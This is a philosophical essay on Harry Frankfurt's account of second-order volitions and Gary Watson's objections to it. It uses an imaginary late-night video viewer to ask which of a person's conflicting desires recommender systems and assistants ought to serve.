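# Second-order volitions as a standard for which preferences should govern a person's action

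## What it means to want to want something

A person has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire of theirs to be the one that moves them to act. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the idea in 1971, in an account of what sets persons apart from other creatures. It offers a test for conflicting desires, under which the desire that should govern is the one the person wants to act on. Philosophers have argued about this test ever since, and it now has a practical use as well. Recommender systems and conversational assistants rely on guesses about what people want, and their designers have to decide what to do when a user's wants conflict.

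Maya, an imaginary user, watches short videos in bed, often past midnight. Some weeks ago she set an 11 pm limit on the app, but most nights she presses the button on her phone that overrides it. At 11:40 the app's recommender has to select her next video, and she may also ask an assistant to find her something funny. Which of her wants should the recommender or the assistant serve?

### Sorting Maya's wants

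At 11:40 Maya wants to watch another video. She also wants to be asleep. Both are first-order desires, which is to say desires to do or have something. Suppose she also wishes that the next video had less of a pull on her. That wish is a second-order desire: a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. If she goes further and wants her desire for sleep to be the one that decides what she does tonight, she has a second-order volition. Lecture notes on Frankfurt's paper from Pomona College put the difference neatly: a second-order volition is a desire for an *effective* desire, one that motivates action. (Frankfurt's word for a being with no second-order volitions at all is "wanton".)

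A desire is second-order if its object is another desire, however sensible or foolish it may be. Maya's wish to sleep is prudent and she has had it for years, but its object is sleep, so it is first-order. She could also have a second-order desire that favors watching videos. If she were overworked, she might wish she could enjoy an idle hour without the nagging thought that she ought to be in bed. How long a desire lasts doesn't determine whether she is happy to act on it either. If she suddenly feels like phoning her sister at ten o'clock, the impulse may be gone in a minute, and she may still be entirely happy to act on it.

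Economists and computer scientists mostly talk about preferences, which are comparisons, such as Maya's preference for the video over sleep. They usually call the higher level a "meta-preference", which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines as a preference about what one's own preferences are or will be.

### From viewing record to user model

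The company behind the app learns little of this. It has a record of Maya's engagement, meaning her measured use of the service: which videos she opened, how many seconds each one stayed on her screen, and what she liked, shared or replied to. Its software uses that record to build a user model, which is whatever the system stores or infers about Maya to predict her behavior and serve her.

In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Brown (2026) follows Thorburn, Bengani and Stray in dividing the choice of videos into four steps. First, moderation removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. A fast filter then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest Maya. A ranking step scores each of the 500 on how engaging she is likely to find it. Finally, a re-ranking step adjusts the list as a whole and might, for instance, break up a run of videos by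 the same creator.

The ranking step bases its predictions mostly on other people's behaviour. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Brown quotes, describes the underlying question as how similar users engaged with similar posts. Videos may count as similar because they have "cooking" in the title, and users because they share an age, a language, a city or a set of friends, though users' past behaviour matters most. So if thousands of people who lingered over the same clips as Maya also lingered over a video of a man restoring a rusty cleaver, the system will probably show her that video.

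Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula from Thorburn and his co-authors:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Value} = {} & 1\cdot\Pr(\text{like}) + 3\cdot\Pr(\text{comment}) + 10\cdot\Pr(\text{share}) + 4\cdot(\text{expected dwell time}) \\
& - 6\cdot\Pr(\text{fake account}) - 7\cdot\Pr(\text{low-quality news}) - 10\cdot\Pr(\text{clickbait})
\end{aligned}
$$

Each Pr is a probability, and dwell time is how long the video stays on screen. This example uses invented numbers, with dwell time in minutes and the fake-account and news terms set to zero. The cleaver video has a 10% chance of a like from Maya, a 1% chance of a comment, a 2% chance of a share, half a minute of expected viewing and a 5% chance of being clickbait. Its score is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.20 + 2.00 − 0.50 = 1.83. A friend's clip from a birthday party has a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment, a 3% chance of a share, twelve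 seconds of expected viewing and no chance of being clickbait. Its score is 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.36. Maya is more likely to like, comment on and share the birthday clip, but the cleaver video scores higher because her predicted viewing time is longer.

The formula has no term for whether Maya is glad to be watching. The penalties come closest, but they are estimates about the video, not about her attitude to wanting it. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) calls engagement signals "often only a crude proxy for user utility" and adds that platforms rarely have data on the utility itself. The platform then records whatever Maya does with the cleaver video and uses that record for its next round of predictions.

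To conclude that Maya wants to watch something because she probably will, we have to assume that her behaviour reveals her preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that nearly all user models rest on this assumption. A preference inferred from what a person chooses or does is called a revealed preference. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, such as the answer Maya would give if someone asked her over breakfast how late she wants to be watching.

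Franklin and colleagues write that developers have largely given up on recommenders that use people's stated ratings, because such systems were worse at predicting behaviour. That reason is slightly circular. If the test of a signal is how well it forecasts behaviour, past behaviour has a head start, and Maya's breakfast answer fails the test exactly because she doesn't live up to it. (Asking has troubles of its own. People misreport their preferences, and the wording of the question can shift the answer.)

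### What the record leaves open

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips almost without noticing, and the host must decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will put the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from the bowl alone.

Brown makes a similar point about a single video view. When someone scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds, the log entry is the same in six different cases. He may enjoy videos of that kind and want more of them. The video may have caught his eye although he has no preference between the two. He may think it a waste of time and prefer videos like the one he skipped, or think both a waste of time and want something else. He may have watched it out of hatred. Or he may not have watched it, because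 his spouse started talking to him.

Over a few hundred evenings, the effect of a talkative spouse on Maya's viewing record would mostly average out. But even a year of data might not show whether she loves the cleaver videos or wishes she could stop watching them, since the record could be identical in both cases. Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that an observer can't reliably infer a person's preferences from their actions. In Brown's example, an onlooker who sees someone light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) apply this point to software in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* A model that assumes people choose rationally may lead to the conclusion that a smoker who is trying and failing to quit truly prefers to smoke.

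Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that an observer cannot work out both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from behavior alone, without adding normative assumptions. Maya could be staying up late because she prefers watching videos and is competently doing what she prefers, or because she prefers to sleep and is bad at acting on that preference. An observer can decide between these explanations only by already having a view about which of her actions are mistakes.

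Brown concludes that behavioural data cannot show a person's second-order preferences. That seems a little too strong, because setting a limit is also behaviour. In an experiment Brown cites, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people put screen-time limits on their phones that were hard to override. Seventy-eight percent of participants set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks, with no reward for doing so, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day (16%) over twelve weeks. That is hard to explain unless many of them wanted a check on their own viewing. Maya's limit is weaker evidence, because one tap undoes it and she usually taps. She may have set it on a whim, or to please a partner. Still, unlike a list of videos and viewing times, it bears on whether she welcomes her desire to watch.

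### Strongest, hers, or best

People who argue about what Maya "really" wants tend to treat three questions as one: which of her desires is strongest, which is truly hers, and which it would be best for her to act on.

Judging roughly from the viewing record, Maya's desire to watch is stronger than her desire to sleep on most nights. Frankfurt doesn't think that strength gives a desire any right to govern. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) compares a desire that a person has disowned but cannot resist to a tyrant, who rules without legitimate authority, and says that such a desire gets no place in the person's order of priorities. Franklin and colleagues are less strict, and warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held first-order preference. If Frankfurt is right and Maya really has disowned the urge to watch, an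 assistant that follows her priorities would give the urge no weight. If Franklin and colleagues are right, a faint wish to be someone who goes to bed early might properly lose to a strong desire to watch cleaver videos.

A desire can be Maya's own even if she doesn't think well of it. Frankfurt allows that people accept some of their desires with approval and others in "weary resignation", and he thinks both make a desire one's own. If Maya wearily admitted that she likes rubbish at midnight and stopped fighting the desire, it would be hers, even though she still wouldn't call it good.

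A desire can be a person's own without being good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a family of theories, including Frankfurt's, on which people govern themselves when their motives agree with whatever mental state represents their point of view. On a strict version of these theories, that mental state need not be especially rational or well informed, and an addict who has no objection to her addiction counts as governing herself. If Maya is wholly content with four hours' sleep, she acts on a desire of her own, even though she may be wrecking her health.

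What would be best for Maya depends on what makes a life go well. Lyngs and colleagues list the usual answers: pleasure, the satisfaction of one's desires, or a set of things that are worth having whatever one happens to want. The test of second-order volitions is meant to identify which desire is truly Maya's, not which of these answers is right. People often use it to judge what would be best for her anyway, and understandably so. Many philosophers hold that satisfying one's true desires is at least part of a good life, and if that is right, finding out which desire is hers helps show what is good for her. But someone who thinks that sleep is good for Maya whatever she wants will not accept that satisfying her true desires is all that matters for her good.

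Kleinberg and colleagues show how quickly the two questions merge. They divide the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking one, treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the "actual" preferences of the person, and then measure the user's welfare by how well that self does. They are open about adopting this perspective, and a model has to start somewhere. Even so, one stipulation has decided both which desires are Maya's and what counts as her good, and her forward-looking self could be wrong about the second. (It could also be the overworking part of her that she would like to overrule.)

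Brown similarly treats second-order desires as profound when he says in passing that people who fail to follow them cannot realise their "most profound aspirations". Only some second-order desires are profound. Maya, for example, might want to want to listen to jazz because a colleague she fancies likes it.

### Four candidate standards

There are four main answers to the question of which of Maya's desires should govern her evening. Frankfurt's answer is the desire she wants to be moved by. The second appeals to her values or plans, with Gary Watson choosing her judgement of what is most worth doing and Michael Bratman her longer-term plans. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder look to how well a motive fits with her whole psychology, so an impulse can belong to her as fully as a resolution does. The fourth answer is her behaviour. Lyngs and colleagues stage a fictional boardroom debate in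 which an executive defends this view, arguing that if people keep watching the cat videos, the algorithm got it right.

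## Frankfurt's 1971 account of second-order volitions

"Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in January 1971, and Watson (1982) reprinted it in *Free Will* alongside his own essay disputing it. Frankfurt opens by objecting that P. F. Strawson and other philosophers used "person" for anything that has both states of consciousness and a body, a description that fits many animals that are not persons in any ordinary sense. He wants the concept to capture the features of ourselves that matter most to us and give us the most trouble. These features needn't be unique to our species, so a non-human animal could in principle be a person, and some human beings might not be.

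Frankfurt proposes that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will. Animals have desires and make choices, and some seem to deliberate. But as far as he can tell, only humans want to have different desires.

### The desire that moves a person to act

Frankfurt uses "want" very broadly. A person can want to do something without feeling anything about it, without knowing that they want to, or while believing that they don't. They can also want to do it and want to refrain. So we can predict very little about what Maya will do at 11:40 just from the fact that she wants to be asleep.

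Frankfurt uses "will" in a special sense, to mean a person's effective desire, the one that moves them (or would move them, if they acted) "all the way to action". This has little to do with willpower, and it differs even from intention. Maya may fully intend to put her phone down at eleven, but if she is still watching at one, her will was to watch.

Frankfurt distinguishes two ways of wanting to have a desire, using the case of a physician who gives psychotherapy to drug addicts. The physician thinks he would help his patients more if he understood what their craving is like, so he wants to want the drug. He wants a real inclination to take it, not just the sensations that go with a craving. But he has no wish to take the drug, and he may sensibly make sure that he couldn't take it if the craving came. He has a second-order desire without a second-order volition, because he doesn't want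 the craving to become his will.

The therapist may not yet have any desire for the drug. A second-order volition, however, requires an existing desire, because a person can only want a desire to move them if they already have it. Frankfurt's example is a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him, so he must already want to concentrate. (Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that there may be odd exceptions, such as an admirer who wants to have the same will as his hero without knowing what the hero wants.) So if Maya had no desire to sleep and only wished she had one, she couldn't have a second-order volition in favour of sleep. Using the account to settle a conflict therefore means choosing among desires the person already has.

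### Freedom of action and freedom of the will

On a familiar philosophical view, people are free when nothing prevents them from doing what they want. The Pomona College notes record a student's difficulty with this view: nothing may be stopping a nicotine addict from smoking, yet he may wish he didn't want to. Frankfurt accepts the familiar view as a rough account of freedom of action, the freedom to do what one wants to do. He then defines freedom of the will by analogy, as the freedom to have the will one wants.

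A creature can have freedom of action without freedom of the will, or the reverse. An animal may be free to run in any direction it likes, but it has no view about which of its desires should move it, so the question of whether its will is free doesn't arise. A man who has lost his freedom of action without noticing can still form his desires as freely as before, although he can no longer carry them out.

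In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider restates both notions as tests that depend partly on what would have happened otherwise. A woman had freedom of action if she did what she willed to do, and would have done something else if she had willed something else. She had freedom of the will if she had the will she wanted, and would have had a different will if she had wanted a different one. The second condition in each test rules out cases where the match is accidental.

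Frankfurt also speaks of acting "of one's own free will", which, despite the phrase, doesn't require a free will. A person acts of their own free will when they do what they want because they want to do it, and the desire that moves them is their will because they want it to be. Whether they could have had another will is irrelevant. Frankfurt connects acting of one's own free will with moral responsibility, and he rejects the common assumption that people are responsible only for what they do with a free will.

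### The three addicts

Frankfurt applies these distinctions to three drug addicts. They have the same physiological addiction, and none of them can resist the craving it produces.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and he wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that his desire to refrain should be his will. He always struggles against the craving but never succeeds. His will is not free, since it isn't the will he wants. Frankfurt grants that both desires are literally the addict's own, and that in taking the drug he does something he wants to do. But by forming the second-order volition, the addict identifies with the desire to refrain, making it more truly his own, and withdraws from the craving. He can therefore sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own and that he takes the drug against his will.

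Frankfurt's 1971 paper does not say whether the unwilling addict is responsible for taking the drug, and the handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Compatibilism* (2019) leaves the question to students. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, takes Frankfurt's answer to be no, and the text supports that reading. If responsibility requires acting of one's own free will, and the unwilling addict acts against his will, then he isn't responsible. Frankfurt later stated a similar view in general terms, holding that people who have renounced an inclination and struggle conscientiously against it are not responsible for what it makes them do, although they may still be responsible for having brought it about.

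Scanlon doubts that disowning an attitude puts it beyond moral criticism. If a man regularly has greedy thoughts that he rejects and never acts on, his rejection affects how we should judge him, but Scanlon thinks the recurrence of the thoughts does too.

The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, but he has no second-order volition about them. It never occurs to him to consider whether he wants the craving or the aversion to move him. Frankfurt won't call him neutral, because that would imply that he had compared the two desires and found them equally acceptable. He may still be clever about getting the drug, since a wanton can reason as well as anyone about how to satisfy a desire. Frankfurt counts all nonhuman animals with desires and all very young children as wantons, and he thinks adults act wantonly too, some more often than others.

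The wanton addict, like the unwilling addict, lacks freedom of the will, but he lacks it "by default" because there is no will that he wants. Frankfurt again doesn't explicitly say whether he is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism summarizes Frankfurt's theory as the rule that people act of their own free will if and only if the action comes from the will they want. On that rule the wanton addict doesn't act of his own free will, and if responsibility requires doing so, he isn't responsible either. This is awkward because it seems to excuse people for never thinking about their desires. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, points out that other people can still morally judge the wanton's indifference to the worth of his desires. Perhaps the rule works better for people who are conflicted about their desires than for people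 who never think about them.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. He wants the drug and has a second-order volition that this desire should be his will. If the craving began to fade, he would do what he could to revive it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version of him also has a first-order desire to abstain, but Frankfurt mentions no such desire and the example works without one. The addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him even if he wanted it not to. On Sider's test, his will matches his second-order volition but lacks the flexibility to change with it. Frankfurt still holds that he takes the drug freely and of his own free will, and that he may be morally responsible for taking it.

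This last verdict depends on a claim about causes. Frankfurt thinks that the addiction and the addict's own wish that the craving be effective both make it effective, and that either would have been enough. Scanlon says it is only a coincidence that the addict acts on a desire he wants to act on. If Scanlon is right, the craving is not the addict's will *because* he wants it to be, and Frankfurt loses his ground for holding him responsible. A reader who doubts that a wish can help cause what was going to happen anyway will find the willing addict the least convincing of the three.

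Frankfurt adds that if someone else had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both of them could be fully responsible for his taking the drug. Similarly, if two people flick different switches for the same light at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the light going on.

### Applying the account to Maya

Frankfurt didn't write his account as a procedure for settling conflicts, but it is easy to turn into one:

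1. List the desires that compete, including any the person would rather not admit to.
2. Find out which of them the person wants to act on.
3. Identify the desire that actually moves the person.
4. Compare the two.

Suppose that at 11:40 Maya wants her desire for sleep to prevail over her desire to watch, but she presses the override button and watches. Her will is then to watch, which conflicts with the will she wants to have, as in the case of the unwilling addict. On a Friday after a hard week, she might instead want her desire for an idle hour to prevail. If she then watches, she has the will she wants, and the procedure has nothing to correct.

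Two other outcomes at the second step leave the procedure without a result. Maya may never have cared which desire moves her in the evening, in which case she is a wanton about her bedtime, however thoughtful she is about the rest of her life. Or she may be torn between wanting to be someone who sleeps properly and wanting to be someone who can relax without watching the clock. Frankfurt says that a person with such an unresolved conflict is in danger of having no second-order volition at all. In severe cases, he thinks, the conflict may paralyse the person or leave them looking on while their desires determine what they do.

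The second step is also the easiest to get wrong, and the therapist example shows one way to do so. If somebody asks Maya whether she is glad that she likes restoration videos, she may well say yes and still not want that taste to decide what she does tonight. Her 11 pm limit doesn't prove that she would rather not have the desire to watch them, since the therapist might also lock the drug away while hoping for the craving. If Maya meant the limit seriously, it is evidence that she didn't want the desire to keep her up, but she may have been happy to have it.

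Grumbling the next morning is also weak evidence of a second-order volition. When two desires conflict, one goes unsatisfied, and Frankfurt notes that even the wanton addict will never be altogether satisfied with what he does. Maya could be cross about being tired, just as she would have been cross about missing the videos, without having a preference about which desire moves her to act. She may also have a second-order volition that she has never put into words. Frankfurt says that some people are moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or effort. So a designer who found no declared resolution in Maya's settings couldn't conclude that she had no second-order volition.

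Unlike the unwilling addict, who can't resist his desire, Maya probably can resist hers, since on some nights she leaves the limit in place. Frankfurt says that the mismatch between the addict's will and the will he wants shows that his will isn't free. By that reasoning, Maya's will isn't free on the nights she overrides the limit. But Frankfurt also defines a free will as one that a person is free to make otherwise, and by that definition she may have had a free will and failed to exercise it. The paper doesn't discuss an addict who could have resisted but didn't, so it would be rash to judge Maya's responsibility by the case of one who couldn't.

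### Capricious volitions and lasting cravings

Frankfurt explicitly denies that a second-order volition has to express a person's better judgement. A person may form one without any moral aim, and may be "capricious and irresponsible" about it, without thinking hard about the consequences. Forming one is a kind of evaluation only because the person prefers being moved by one desire to being moved by another. Watson also remarks that Frankfurt places no restrictions on their content. Maya might want her desire for sleep to prevail because she read in a magazine that successful people go to bed early, and her volition would be as genuine as one she reached after a month of reflection.

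Frankfurt's definition sets no minimum duration for a volition, which causes trouble when Maya changes her mind. At breakfast she wants her desire to sleep to determine what she does that evening, but at 11:40 she sincerely wants her desire to watch videos to determine it. The account describes her correctly at both times without ranking one over the other. Anyone who wants to call the breakfast volition her real one needs a reason from outside the account, perhaps that she was rested or had thought about it longer.

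First-order desires, too, can be brief or lasting whether or not the person endorses them, as with Maya's urge to phone her sister. The examples in this table show all four combinations of duration and endorsement.

| | Brief desire | Lasting desire |
|---|---|---|
| Maya wants it to move her | A sudden urge to phone her sister | A wish, years old, to get enough sleep |
| Maya does not want it to move her | A flash of spite that tempts her to send a cruel reply | A craving for cigarettes that she has fought since college |

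A system that ignored brief desires and served lasting ones would handle the cruel reply and the sleep correctly, but it would wrongly suppress the phone call and satisfy the craving. How often it made such mistakes would depend on the person. For somebody whose sudden urges are nearly all regrettable, brevity might be a tolerable proxy for lack of endorsement, but a designer would need a separate way of finding out what the person endorses to check that.

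Frankfurt's smaller example of a brief and welcome desire is a man who, in an idle moment, feels like flicking away a crumb. He is willing to act on the desire, but he wouldn't mind if it disappeared before he did. Frankfurt says the man doesn't *care* about flicking the crumb, because to care about something is to want to go on wanting it, and to take steps to refresh the desire if it fades. Rousse's *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt* traces this distinction between caring and desire to *The importance of what we care about* (Frankfurt 1982), an essay published eleven years after the 1971 paper.

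Caring about something involves time, but it depends on the person's commitment to the desire rather than on how long the desire lasts. The willing addict cares about the drug in this sense because he would revive his craving if it weakened. The unwilling addict's craving may last as long, but he would be overjoyed to lose it.

### From a theory of persons to a rule for action

So far the account describes people and doesn't imply that Maya ought to go to bed, or that an app ought to help her do so. Frankfurt says a theory of free will should explain why we don't credit other animals with free will and why anybody would want to have it. He uses both conditions against Roderick Chisholm, who held that in a free action the person starts a chain of events that no earlier event has caused. Frankfurt replies that Chisholm gives no reason to deny that a rabbit does the same when it moves its leg,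 and that nobody would have reason to prefer moving a hand this way to moving it in the ordinary way. A theory could meet both conditions and still have no bearing on which desires people should act on.

Frankfurt's explanation of why free will is desirable supplies part of an argument for letting second-order volitions govern action. People who have the will they want are spared the frustration of feeling like helpless bystanders to their own conduct. This gives Maya some reason to bring her will into line with her second-order volition, but other reasons may outweigh it. Frankfurt mentions people who are nasty when they want to be nasty. They have the will they want, just as people who are kind when they want to be kind do, but few readers would conclude that their nastiness should govern what they do.

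A rule about which of a person's desires *other* people should serve needs still more support. The willing addict wants the drug and wants to want it, so a dealer who sells it to him is serving the desire he endorses. A friend who refuses to fetch it may still be doing better by him. To show that the friend is wrong, one would need a premise about what people owe to one another's endorsed desires, for example that respect for the addict's choices matters more here than his health. If Maya has asked an assistant to help her keep to a bedtime, the assistant might be bound to help, but largely because she asked, and she could have asked without having any second-order volition.

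Frankfurt's account also faces a practical difficulty when people disagree about what someone endorses. *Disputing Autonomy* argues that theories like Frankfurt's have trouble explaining how people claim autonomy, dispute one another's claims and settle those disputes, because such theories treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter when it is a normative and practical one. Suppose Maya tells her assistant at 11:40 p.m. that she really does want to stay up, but the assistant has a note from last week asking it not to believe her when she says so. If the assistant knew exactly what her first- and second-order desires were, that would help a great deal, but it wouldn't settle how much authority she has tonight to override the instruction she gave last week.

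The more basic gap concerns Maya alone. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, complains that Frankfurt never explains what would make a higher-level endorsement or rejection "rightfully binding". Frankfurt treated identification as a source of reasons in his later lectures, but he had not yet argued for this in 1971. Watson objects that a second-order desire is simply one more desire, with no special authority unless the person identifies with it in turn. If he is right, Maya's wish to watch and her wish that sleep should prevail are just two conflicting desires, and she still needs a reason to side with her second-order volition.

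## Why a second-order volition should have authority over other wants

Watson and Frankfurt both wanted to explain how one of a person's desires can be more truly their own than another, even though all of them are theirs in the obvious sense. In "Free Agency" (1975), Watson objected that sorting desires into orders couldn't explain this.

### The objection, step by step

Applied to Maya, Watson's argument goes like this:

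1. Maya wants to watch another video and also wants to sleep. According to Frankfurt, she identifies with the desire for sleep because she has a second-order volition that it should move her.
2. That volition is itself a desire. It differs from the other two only in having a desire as its object.
3. A person can have competing desires and not care which of them prevails. Frankfurt's wanton addict is like this.
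4. Maya could be in the same position one level up. She could have a second-order volition, along with wishes that oppose it, and not care which of them prevails.
5. So her volition settles where she stands only if something else gives it authority.
6. If a third-order volition gives it authority, the same question arises about the third-order volition, and then about a fourth, without end.
7. If she simply stops at some level, the choice of level is arbitrary.
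8. Either way, a desire doesn't get authority from its place in the hierarchy.

To add second-order volitions to a conflict, Watson writes, is "just to increase the number of contenders".

The endless series in step 6 is only part of the problem. Even if Maya had infinitely many orders of desire, all in favour of sleep, Watson could still ask why they should outrank her wish to watch, since each is just one more competing desire. So a good reply has to show where the series stops and explain why whatever it stops at has authority over the rest.

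Frankfurt could try to reject step 2. Scanlon quotes a later essay in which Frankfurt says that passions such as jealousy and craving make no claims on us and move us only by "sheer brute force". Scanlon infers that, for Frankfurt, first-order and second-order desires are different sorts of thing. In that case Maya's volition isn't just another desire competing with the rest. But then its authority comes from whatever makes it different, and the fact that it is about a desire is at most a sign of that difference.

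Scanlon also doubts that ordinary desires are brute forces. When he wants a second piece of chocolate cake, the taste strikes him as a reason to eat it, even if he judges that it isn't good enough. Maya's urge to see the end of the cleaver video is probably similar, in that she sees some reason to keep watching. She would enjoy it, and there are only four minutes left.

### Frankfurt's three answers

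Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He grants that there is no theoretical limit to the orders of desire, and says that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from obsessively forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thinks the series can end without being cut off arbitrarily. When a person identifies *decisively* with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. His example is a man who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he also wants to have that second-order volition, the man can properly reply that the question doesn't arise. Frankfurt thinks it matters little whether we say the commitment generates an endless series of confirming desires or removes the point of asking about them.

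Watson replies that this is either lame or a concession. If being decisive just means refusing to form desires of a higher order, it is the arbitrary stop of step 7. If it means something more, that something gives the volition its authority, and the hierarchy is secondary. He adds that a person can commit to a course of action, such as going to bed at eleven, without forming any desire about a desire. Watson seems to be right about the 1971 text. Decisiveness shows only that Maya has stopped asking, which people can do for good or bad reasons. At 11:40, with her thumb over the override button, she might be perfectly decisive about watching.

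Frankfurt answered the charge of arbitrariness in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), which compares making a commitment with ending a calculation. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the result, and then check the check. Arithmetic has no rule for when to stop, but if she is confident that further checking would give the same total, stopping isn't arbitrary, even though she may be wrong. Similarly, a commitment is decisive if the person making it believes that no further accurate inquiry would change their mind. Scanlon reports that Frankfurt now treats the commitment as a decision made for a reason.

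The 1987 essay also distinguishes two things such a decision can do. It can rank two competing desires, in which case both remain fully the person's own, or it can reject one of them, so that it is "excluded entirely as an outlaw". If Maya decides that sleep comes before videos on weeknights, her desire to watch is still fully her own, and she can act on it on Saturday. If she decides that the spite behind a cruel reply shouldn't count with her at all, her decision rules out acting on it on any day.

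This stops the regress without an arbitrary cut, but it leaves the source of the authority unclear. A column of figures has a correct total whether or not anyone checks it, and checking is a way of finding that total. If there are similar facts about what Maya has most reason to do, then the authority comes from those reasons, and Frankfurt's position is close to Watson's. If there are no such facts, her confidence that she won't change her mind is a prediction about herself, and it is hard to see how a prediction could give one of her desires the right to govern. Another problem is that Maya might decide in favour of sleep on Sunday, for good reasons and without reservation, and find by Thursday that the decision has little influence on her.

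Frankfurt's "The Faintest Passion" (1992) explains identification by satisfaction instead of an act of commitment. A person identifies with a desire when they have a higher-order desire that endorses it and are *satisfied* with that endorsement. Being satisfied means having no inclination to change one's condition, or an absence of "restlessness or resistance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*). So a woman can be satisfied with her flat while agreeing that a bigger one would be better, if she has no interest in moving.

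Satisfaction deals with the regress better than Frankfurt's two earlier answers. Those answers added a commitment or a decision to Maya's psychology, and one could always ask whether she endorsed it. Satisfaction is an absence of restlessness, not a further attitude that needs endorsement. Asking whether she is satisfied with being satisfied is only asking again whether she has any inclination to make a change.

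Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction does less well at explaining authority. After months of failing to keep her bedtime, Maya may no longer resist staying up at one in the morning because she is too worn out. Rostbøll argues in *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) that satisfaction may be necessary for freedom but isn't sufficient, because satisfaction that merely happens to someone doesn't make them free. He says we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied. Frankfurt partly anticipates this objection by requiring that the absence of restlessness come from the person's own appreciation of their condition. That requirement excludes someone under sedation and a wanton who has never thought about their condition, but it doesn't clearly exclude Maya, who understands hers. Frankfurt would accept this result, since he holds that weary resignation can make a desire one's own. But even if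 resignation makes the desire hers, it seems a poor reason for letting the desire govern.

A person can also take a shortcut to satisfaction by changing her second-order volition instead of her will. *It's Easy Being Free* points out that when the two conflict, changing either one ends the conflict. Maya could learn to put the phone down, or she could stop wanting her desire for sleep to prevail. The paper adds that revising the volition may even be more rational, since second-order volitions arguably respond better to reasons. Maya might revise hers because her bedtime was always too early, or she might lower her standard to spare herself from failing every day, and she might end up equally satisfied in both cases.

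*The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* defends Frankfurt by arguing that critics who look for normative foundations often miss his aim of describing how people avoid being passive about what they care about. Scanlon similarly sees the emphasis of Frankfurt's work shift, over twenty-five years, from moral responsibility to an ideal of psychic health. This defence is fair, but it doesn't provide a standard for resolving conflicts between desires, because a description of a healthy will doesn't imply that Maya ought to act on one desire tonight rather than another.

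In his later work, Frankfurt finds authority in love. He holds that reason and love both provide decisive motivations and rigorous constraints, and Scanlon quotes him as saying that the claims of love have "not simply power but authority". If Maya gets up at six to look after her father, her love for him may well settle whether she should go to bed early tonight. Without such a connection, love may not settle the question, since few people love an early night for its own sake. Scanlon also disagrees with Frankfurt about the source of love's authority. Frankfurt traces it to the lover's identity, so that betraying what one loves is also betraying oneself, while Scanlon explains what love involves by the reasons that the lover sees.

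### Judgements about what is worth doing

Watson's own answer is that people identify with what they value. Valuing something is different from wanting it, which he illustrates with a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The mother sees no value at all in drowning the child, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

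Watson thinks such a desire can also last. A man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil may have them for years and see no value in them. He differs from a celibate who thinks that sex is good but celibacy is better, because the celibate believes he is giving up something good.

Watson takes a person's values to be the principles and ends that they would, in a cool moment and without self-deception, say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Together with the person's beliefs about the facts, these values produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. People act freely to the extent that the values and beliefs that produce these judgements also determine their actions.

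Watson argues that values have the authority that second-order volitions lack because nobody can step back from all their values at once. Maya can stop valuing early nights, but only on the basis of something else she values, such as the company of friends who stay up late. If she gave up every value, she would have no basis for rejecting anything. So she has to rely on other values to decide whether to go along with a particular one. She can keep questioning her values in this way without appealing to a higher order of desire.

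This also explains why second-order volitions *seem* to have authority. People usually ask what is worth doing before they ask which of their desires should move them, and their answer to the first question mostly settles the second. If Maya thinks she should sleep because she is short-tempered with everyone when she's tired, she also has a reason to want her desire for sleep to prevail. Her volition is then a fairly good sign of what she values, but its authority comes from those values.

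Under Watson's distinction, people can value pleasures. They value eating partly because they get hungry, and he thinks most of us would feel we had lost something if capsules did away with hunger. Maya may likewise judge that an hour of aimless watching is worth having because she feels like it. Some stern thoughts, on the other hand, don't express values. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may still recoil from it after they stop seeing any reason to stay married. If Maya's guilt about late nights is left over from childhood in this way, it is no more her judgement than her urge to watch is.

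Charles Taylor, whose essay "Responsibility for Self" Watson reprints, thinks that judgements of worth need a richer vocabulary than "more" and "less". In Taylor's example, a man who overeats can think of his problem in terms of cholesterol and weight, or in terms of dignity and degradation. Maya can think of hers as getting six hours' sleep instead of seven, or as whether she controls her evenings. The second description gives her a reason to resist the next video even when she can sleep late the next day. But Taylor allows that such descriptions can be mistaken, so a grand one doesn't prove that she is right about what matters.

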